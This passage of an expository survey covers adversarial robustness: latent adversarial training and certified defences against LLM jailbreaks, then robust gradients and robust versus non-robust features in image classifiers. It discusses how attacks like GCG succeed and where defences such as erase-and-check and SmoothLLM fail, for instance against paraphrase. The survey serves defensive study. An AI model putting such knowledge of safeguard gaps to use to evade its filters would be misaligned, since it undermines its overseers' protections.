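Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used this method to try to remove harmful abilities that ordinary fine-tuning tends only to suppress. They reasoned that hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing those layers' activations might reach the harmful abilities more directly.

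Split the network into an early part h, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into a response. For each prompt, the attack finds

δ = the change with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that minimises L( g(h(x) + δ), ŷ ),

and training then adjusts the parameters to minimise L( g(h(x) + δ), y ). The attack pushes the activations towards the harmful response ŷ, and training teaches the rest of the network to refuse anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. As with embeddings, a few gradient steps replace the search through strings.

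They added this to embedding training and compared the combination with refusal training, which uses the same kind of data without perturbations. The table gives averages over three runs for Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Average success of five attacks | Most successful attack | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 100% | 21.8% | 48.8% | – |
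| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 7.2% | 14.3% | 1 |
| Embedding and latent training | 61.3% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 9 |

Usefulness fell only slightly, with a 2.5-point drop on MMLU and almost no over-refusal. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not test embedding training alone on Llama-3-8B, so we can't tell from these figures how much the latent perturbations added. They did run that comparison on Llama 2, where the combination was the most robust on average. R2D2 took about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combination.

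The success rates may be too high because the automated judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But Sheshadri and colleagues manually found prompts that still worked against their trained Llama-3 model.

### Do larger models gain more?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. These tasks have a correct label, so nobody has to judge whether a response is harmful. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When the task was classifying film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

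Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds of 1,000 examples each lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more computation that they needed more overall. They kept any initial advantage but did not increase it.

Larger models did generalise better to a change in the threat model. After training against strings at the end of a prompt, they also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

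For a given model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training forced the attacker to use more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. Each increase in model size shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from classifiers and call for tests on a wider range of chat models.

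Evidence from chat models on whether size improves robustness is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict robustness across seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a reward model, which scores other models' responses, in three sizes and found that the middle size was generally the most robust.

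Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break larger models, but its success rate was similar across sizes. A larger model can therefore take more computation to attack without being safer from an attacker who has enough of it.

It is unclear how much the developers of 2025 and 2026 models use adversarial training. Howe and colleagues call it industry-standard, but they cite no developer's account of using it. They think the leading companies probably also use separate models to screen inputs and outputs. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three recent Anthropic models resisted most attacks but failed under sustained adaptive testing, and that newer versions were not always more robust.

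### What certificates for text guarantee

A certificate for text has to limit the edits an attacker can make to a prompt, rather than an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) measures these edits by the number of tokens added. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

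Suppose an attacker may append up to 20 tokens to a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, for 21 checks in total. One of these versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, no appended string of up to 20 tokens can get it past erase-and-check. A filter that catches 95% of unaltered harmful requests therefore catches at least 95% of them under this attack. The proof needs no assumption about how the filter works.

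The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, and the extra checks cause more safe prompts to be rejected. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. Errors on similar texts are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the paper confirms that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erased length grows. Running time is the other main limitation. If the attacker can insert three tokens anywhere, the filter must check 166,751 versions of a 100-token prompt.

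Smoothing can certify robustness to a number of replaced tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random selection of the prompt's meaningful tokens, classifies what remains as safe or harmful, and takes a vote over many selections. The proof is simpler than the one for Gaussian noise because whenever a selection leaves out every token the attacker changed, the classifier sees the same text it would have seen without the attack.

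Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each selection keeps 10, and 95% of selections lead to the label "harmful". If the attacker replaces five tokens, 58% of selections contain none of the replacements. At most 42% of the votes can change, so "harmful" still has a majority of at least 53%. With six replacements, the share for "harmful" could fall to 47%, so the certified radius is five tokens. Keeping 50 tokens would make the text much easier to classify, but a single replacement would then appear in half the selections, and the method could not certify robustness to even one replacement.

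*SmoothLLM* (2023) protects the response itself. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded, and returns one of the responses that agrees with the vote. Its certificate assumes that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more of its characters change. The guarantee then depends on how often the random changes alter at least k characters of the string. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character string, changing 10% of the characters alters at least eight in the string in 86% of copies. If k is 8, a vote over ten copies blocks the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

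Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate declined gradually as the number of changed characters, k, increased, and did not reach zero. For GCG against Llama 2, their fitted curve is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume that an attack with at least k changed characters still has a small chance of working, capped at a value such as 5%, and recalculate the guarantee.

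This is more realistic, but the new certificate depends on an average over known attacks. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string works on 5% of altered copies, in which case a vote over ten copies will block nearly all of the strings. It could also mean that 5% of strings work on every copy. The vote will block none of those, and an attacker will look for them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Their result therefore predicts performance only against familiar attacks, whereas erase-and-check gives a guarantee against every string of the stated length.

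None of these bounds covers paraphrase. "Book a table for two tonight" and "Reserve us dinner this evening, party of two" mean the same thing, but almost every token differs. A certificate for five replaced tokens does not apply, and erasing tokens from the second sentence never produces the first. A limit high enough to cover paraphrases would also cover unrelated requests of the same length, which need different responses. A certificate for paraphrase would need a mathematical definition of "same meaning", and nobody has one precise enough for a proof.

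### Can a finite set of guardrails be enough?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of rules and filters can stop every adversarial prompt (EIN Presswire, *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, bases this claim on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

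The proof concerns all the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many of these if prompts can be any length, since adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x.
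2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepts, and output that prompt.
3. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number n, and writing down one million takes just 20 bits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits.
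4. A program shorter than n bits has now output x, which contradicts the statement it found a proof of. So no such proof exists, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

This is a known version of Gödel's theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin. It does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because the unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev defines every prompt in the proof as blocked by the policy. The search program also has to go through these prompts, so the proof assumes a reliable way to recognise them.

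A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample, because it has only one rule and blocks every harmful prompt. It is useless, but the theorem does not exclude it, because the theorem has no condition about answering harmless prompts.

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a finite table could in principle list the correct decision for each one. Nobody could build such a table, and Vassilev is right that nobody can test every prompt a modern model accepts. But that is a practical limit, and showing it does not require Gödel's theorem.

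*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves something closer to the claim, about programs that an AI agent asks a computer to run. If "dangerous" refers to what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A guardrail could still block every dangerous program by also blocking some harmless ones, the same compromise that erase-and-check makes with prompts.

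Neither result rules out certificates for a limited threat model, or a system that attackers can break only rarely and at great expense. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding the next one costs more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible even if the theorem doesn't support it. But following it may be expensive, because the defender's costs rose faster than the attacker's in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

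## Robust models' gradients and the images they produce

The claim that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret was originally based on Goodfellow and colleagues' impression of one figure, which showed the weights of an adversarially trained digit classifier beside those of an ordinary one. They did not measure the difference. Another figure showed the perturbation that most harms an ordinary linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s. They said people would not readily connect this perturbation with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

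In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues moved the comparison from weights to input gradients, which researchers can compute for any network and any image.

### How a gradient image is made

A gradient image displays the input gradient that FGSM uses, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. For a colour picture, the gradient has three numbers per pixel, which can be rescaled and shown as red, green and blue intensities. Tsipras and colleagues clipped the numbers at three standard deviations from their mean and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.002, a gradient of 0 appears as mid-grey, 0.003 appears as 0.75, and anything above 0.006 appears at full brightness. Multiplying every gradient by 100 would give the same image, so these images can be used to compare networks' gradient patterns but not their overall sensitivity.

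On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, the gradient images of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other visible features of the object. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet that keeps nine broad groups of classes, such as dogs and birds.

Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. This produced noisy copies of the original photographs on ordinary networks, but pictures that often looked like members of another class on robust ones. Blending such a picture with the original gave plausible intermediate images. The result is also some evidence against gradient masking, since following a masked gradient would not produce meaningful images. However, all of this evidence is visual, and the researchers called their gradient experiments "only exploratory".

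The name "perceptually aligned gradients" comes from *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019). Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers have used it for two things. One is a gradient image that highlights the relevant parts of a photograph. The other is the image produced by following the gradient for many steps, recomputing it at each step, until the photograph resembles another class.

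### Recovering an image from its representation

The layer before a classifier's output turns an image x into a list of activations R(x), called the image's representation. The last layer is a linear classifier on this list. In ResNet-50, R(x) has 2,048 numbers, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528, so many different images must share nearly the same representation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues asked whether those images also look alike to people.

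They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and used gradient descent to find the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

With an ordinary network, the search found a close match while the picture still looked almost exactly like the source, but when the network was adversarially trained, the picture came to resemble the target whichever source the search started from, including random noise. The resemblance also appeared for targets from classes the network had never seen in training.

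Engstrom and colleagues limited the ℓ2 length of δ and measured how close the search could get to the target's representation. With the ordinary network, the search found a close match within a small distance of the source, but with the robust network it needed a limit far larger than 3, the budget used in training. This shows that an image tends to need a large change before its robust representation matches that of a different-looking image. Distance alone doesn't show that the changes are meaningful; the evidence for that comes from looking at the resulting images.

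The same method can interpolate between two photographs. To find a midpoint, it averages R(x₁) and R(x₂) and searches for an image whose representation matches the average. Averaging the pixels gives a double exposure, with both objects faintly visible, but the robust network's results looked like plausible mixtures. Engstrom and colleagues again relied on pictures as evidence.

Engstrom and colleagues also looked at single units, by searching for the δ that maximises one entry of R(x₀ + δ). Ordinary networks tend to produce meaningless patterns under this search, so researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but then nobody can tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints. The robust network produced recognisable features without these constraints. A given unit produced the same feature from different starting images,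 and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. They labelled two such features "stripes" and "red limbs". By stopping the search early, they could add stripes to a photograph and leave the rest mostly intact.

This is a stricter test than a gradient image because it checks the interpretation against real photographs. But the researchers chose the labels themselves and did not count how many of the units had a recognisable meaning. The robust network was also less accurate, classifying 57.9% of clean images correctly on full ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

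### Generating images with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarially trained classifiers to generate and edit images. To generate an image of a given class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of that class and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then ran PGD on that image to lower the loss for the class, using 60 steps of size 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 40.

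That budget is large enough to change every intensity in a 224 × 224 image by about 26/255, whereas the training budget of 3 allows about 2/255. The network was therefore generating images with much larger changes than adversarial training had directly covered.

The researchers measured quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels are varied. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10 they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2.

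The ImageNet score is misleading. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other classifiers too, including the one that computes the score. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 7.4 for BigGAN and 36.0 for the robust classifier (lower is better).

A robust classifier can also be used for super-resolution, which means turning a small image into a larger, sharper one. The classifier's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53, compared with 21.30 for a standard method of enlarging images. The difference is statistically clear but amounts to only about 5% less squared error, and the classifier also used the image's class label.

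For the other tasks, the evidence is a set of pictures, many of them chosen at random. Santurkar and colleagues filled in missing patches, turned sketches into photographs, painted features such as grass onto chosen areas, and changed horses into zebras. They included failures, such as patches filled in with obviously wrong content. The ImageNet classifier used for these pictures was 45% accurate, so a network can produce recognisable features of 1,000 classes while mislabelling most photographs.

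Researchers trained a network to tell horses from zebras under an ℓ∞ budget, but following its gradient did not turn zebras into horses. This failure is particularly useful for interpretation because it revealed that the network had learned the background. It appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Robust training therefore does not guarantee that a network relies on the object, even when its gradients visibly change the picture.

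### Is adversarial training necessary?

These experiments all used adversarial training, so the effect might have come from that procedure rather than from robustness. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise and averaged its gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image at each PGD step. With an ℓ2 budget of 40, PGD again produced images that resembled the target class.

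At a noise level of σ = 1, the search tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Even at σ = 0.5, images often lacked overall structure. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues did not measure image quality numerically.

Part of this effect may come from the averaging. SmoothGrad, a popular visualisation method, averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an image, and the results usually look sharper than a single gradient. Srinivas and colleagues treat this as another case of the same phenomenon, because the average is the gradient of a smoothed classifier. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a further reason by deriving how the loss on noisy images changes with the amount of noise and showing that the result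 includes a term for gradient alignment.

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) provide evidence on how much robustness the effect requires. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets as small as 1/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy against ten-step PGD, a fairly weak attack.

| Training budget ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
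|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradient images followed the photographs for every training budget, including 1/255. A large perturbation of 32/255 made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer. The network trained at 1/255 lost no clean accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues describe such networks as not very robust, and this one would count as nearly defenceless on the usual benchmark of 8/255. But at 4/255 it still classified 34% of images correctly, while the ordinary network classified almost none. The experiment therefore shows that a little robustness is enough to produce these effects, but not that they occur without any.

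More robustness may not help. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained networks to identify bird species and used heat maps of the important areas to draw a box around each bird. For an ordinary network, the box overlapped sufficiently with one drawn by a person in 60.4% of images. This rose to 77.9% with the smallest training budget, then fell to 69.9% with the largest. Heat maps are not input gradients, so the evidence is indirect, but it has the advantage of comparing the network's boxes with ones people drew.

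### Distance to the boundary in a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows why robustness and alignment might go together. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, consider a classifier whose answer is the sign of w·x. The gradient of the score with respect to x is w, the same for every input. The smallest ℓ2 change that flips the answer has length

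|w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the same quantity the alignment, because it is largest when the gradient has the same pattern as the image. In this case, robustness and alignment are equal.

A linear classifier with weights (1, 3) gives the input x = (1, 0) a score of 1, and the input lies 1/√10, or about 0.32, from the decision boundary. The gradient points mostly along the second coordinate, where the input is zero, so it looks little like the input. With weights (1, 0), the score is still 1, but the distance rises to 1 and the gradient equals the input.

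The equality between the alignment and the distance to the boundary fails once the classifier has a bias b, a constant added to the score. Take the input (1, 0). With weights (1, 0) and b = −0.9, the gradient matches the input, but the score is 0.1 and a change of 0.1 reaches the boundary. With weights (0, 1) and b = 1, the distance is 1 but the gradient is perpendicular to the input. In general, the distance is at most the alignment plus |b|/‖w‖₂.

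ReLU networks without biases behave like the first case. Near x, the gradient-based estimate of the distance to the closest competing class equals the alignment computed from the difference between the two classes' scores. Real networks have biases, and Etmann and colleagues derived a bound with a similar correction term.

They tested the relationship on networks trained with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which makes them more robust without using adversarial examples. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Across individual images, the two were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. In an ImageNet network, the gradient pointed towards the image about as often as away from it, and the rise in the median reflects a wider spread in both directions.

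The linear argument explains the trend across networks better than it explains any particular gradient image. It may apply more closely to more robust networks. In the ImageNet experiments, alignment made up less than 55% of the bound for the least robust network and almost 85% for the most robust. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks are more linear around their inputs.

Alignment is also only a rough measure of what people recognise. It changes if pixel intensities run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and it leaves out a network's correct response to a missing pen stroke, because the image is zero there.

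### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues start from the idea that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, an idea Tanay and Griffin also used to explain adversarial examples. They model this region as a manifold, a surface that looks flat from close up. From any image, small steps in directions along the surface give other natural images. The remaining directions lead off the surface.

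In the linear example, suppose every natural input has a second coordinate of 0. The manifold is then the horizontal axis, and changing the second coordinate moves an input off it. In ordinary training, the update to each weight is proportional to the corresponding input, so the second weight stays at its starting value, say 3. This weight has no effect on clean accuracy, but an attacker can use it. Adversarial training, noise or a penalty on the gradient would all shrink it, because each penalizes sensitivity in that direction. The first weight remains because the network uses it to classify.

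Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction equally, while the ordinary classification loss preserves it only along the manifold of natural images. The remaining gradient therefore lies mostly along that manifold, where changes turn one natural image into another.

Srinivas and colleagues make part of this exact. Add small Gaussian noise u to an image, and let u_off be the part that leads off the manifold. A model is robust off the manifold to the extent that this ratio is small:

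average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))².

They proved that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the ratio approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. This is because a small change u alters f by about g·u, where g is the gradient. For independent noise of standard deviation σ, the average squared change in f is about σ²‖g‖², and the part of the noise off the manifold alone gives about σ²‖g_off‖². The limiting ratio is 9/10 with weights (1, 3) and 0 with weights (1, 0).

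A gradient can lie on the manifold of natural images and still not look meaningful, for example if it changes only the background in a photo of an animal. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that don't. They show that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely on the signal, because changing the distractor doesn't change the probability of any class. They hypothesise that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it lies on the signal.

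They tested networks trained with PGD, with randomized smoothing and with gradient penalties, and all were more robust off the data manifold than on it. To measure how meaningful a gradient looks, they compared it with the gradient of a diffusion model, which points towards more natural images. This measure correlated well with off-manifold robustness. They also distinguished three levels of robustness: weak robustness, robustness that brings a network close to the best possible classifier, and excessive robustness. That division could explain why Aggarwal and colleagues' bounding boxes around birds were best at the smallest perturbation budget.

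The measure replaces one person's judgement of a picture with a number, but it compares models with each other and involves no human participants. The division into signal and distractor also does not hold on common datasets. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST has no distractor, and that in datasets with many varied classes the background often carries information about the label.

A more serious difficulty is that a pattern can be informative without being recognisable. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, 10,000 weak features together predict the label better than the single strong one. These features all count as signal, so the most accurate classifier's gradient would lie on the signal but be spread thinly across them. The noise in that task also fills every direction, so there are no off-manifold directions in which a model could be robust. If photographs contain similar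 faint patterns, the hypothesis must also require that people can see the informative patterns. Ilyas and colleagues built datasets to test whether photographs contain such patterns.

### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. For each image x and class c, they chose a target direction g(x, c) and minimised

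L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ over c of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓf_c(x), g(x, c) ) ].

Here f_c is the network's output for class c, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of f_c and the target. The simplest target points from the image towards the average training image of class c. Others point towards a single example of the class or towards the class member nearest to x. A more principled version takes the directions from a diffusion model. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the loss doesn't simply reward small gradients, which would bring some robustness whatever their direction.

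The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones. Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, and better results when training images were scarce. Networks with better-aligned gradients also tended to be more robust. Adding the alignment term to existing adversarial training methods raised robustness by up to 2.24% against the kind of attack used in training and up to 5.25% against other kinds.

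The classifier never trains on perturbed images directly, but some of its targets come from diffusion models, which train on noisy images. Those targets therefore contain information about the image space around each photograph. The targets based on class averages and nearest images do not have this problem.

The experiments support a strong tendency for robustness and aligned gradients to occur together in trained networks. Every form of robust training tried here, including PGD, smoothing and gradient penalties, has produced recognisable gradients, and training for aligned gradients has produced robustness. But neither property logically implies the other. Of the two linear classifiers with a bias, one has a perfectly aligned gradient and is easy to attack, while the other is robust with no alignment.

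The tendency is too weak for inferring one property from the other in a particular network. Training at 1/255 is enough to produce a recognisable gradient image, so such an image is poor evidence of high robust accuracy. A robust network's gradient can also point to the wrong object, as it did in the classifier that associated horses with blue sky.

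## Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a dog's ears or a faint texture. An attacker can change the texture, and with it the network's prediction, without visibly changing the dog. On this account, the network has learned a real pattern in the data, so fixing faults such as overfitting would not make it robust. Adversarial examples made for one network would also fool others, because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

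### Definitions

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change:

average of [ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

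A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

The artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. Its strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower this only to 0.86. The average of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.89, but the same attacker can lower it to −0.89. Without an attack, the strong feature and the average are almost equally useful, so ordinary training has almost no basis for favouring one over the other.

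### Rebuilding images from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial vulnerability comes from the data by building a version of CIFAR-10 that contains mainly the features a robust network uses.

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, take another training image at random and change it by gradient descent until its representation in the robust network is close to that of x.
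3. Give the result the label of x.
4. Train a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without any attacks.
5. Test the new network on the original test images.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's representation.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
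|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the images rebuilt from the robust network was partly robust, so vulnerability depends on the training data as well as the training method. The result held when the new network had a different architecture, which suggests that the images do not merely encode the first network's weights.

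However, the new network is much less robust than the one that supplied the features. In a similar run, robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77% on the rebuilt training images, 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on the original test images. The loss therefore comes partly from overfitting and partly from differences between rebuilt images and real photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the original figure. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was 12.4% in one case and 3.5% in another. They concluded that the supposedly robust features are not robust. But an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 0.87, so the ℓ∞ test is harder than either of the original ones. In both sets of results, rebuilding the data provides some robustness against small budgets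 and little against larger ones.

### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment asks whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to change the image so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

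In one version, the target class is random. In the other, it is always the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". The changes to the images are nearly invisible, so a person who learned from the shifted labels would call every cat a deer and score 0% on the test.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
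|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the shifted-label version, the new network's training images labelled "deer" were all cats, with a faint pattern added that made another network classify them as deer. The new network learned to associate this pattern with the label, and could then recognise real deer because photographs of deer contain the pattern too. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the other network, what the new network learned from them would have been useless on real photographs.

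The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet ones, since guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" could score 58% unless the test set was rebalanced.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label, the one a person would give, on 16.2% of test images. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the correct one only 5.8%. Small changes to an image barely affect a robust network's answer, so these perturbations carried little information about the target class. The new network therefore learned from what the pictures visibly showed.

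They also trained five architectures on shifted-label data made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these data were also misled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, which supports their explanation of why attacks transfer between models.

### Information that leaks from robust features

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the wrong-label experiments, and that no replication attempt failed. Most of the disagreement was about what the results mean.

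Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation can also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them. After the attack, it averages +0.1 on images labelled "cat" and −0.1 on images labelled "dog". A network can learn from this small difference and then classify real photographs, where the feature has its full strength.

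When the labels are shifted, leakage doesn't help. The feature has a value of 0.9 for cats labelled "dog" and −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat", so a network that learns it will misclassify real photographs.

Goh measured the effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% test accuracy after training on the random-label data but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted-label data. The 23.5% is a minimum because a deep network could use more complicated robust features. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.

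In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had created the shifted-label data partly to rule out leakage. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that data. The 43.7% figure is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% figure.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that mislead one network and teach other networks nothing. The attack on a network C uses ten other networks C₁ to C₁₀ and minimises

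L(C, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(Cᵢ, x + δ, y),

where t is the target class and y the correct one. It pushes C towards the wrong answer while keeping the other networks right, which removes any pattern that they share. The table compares this attack with PGD. The last two columns show how a new network performs after training on the altered images with shifted labels.

| Attack | Misleads C | Misleads a new network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
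|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
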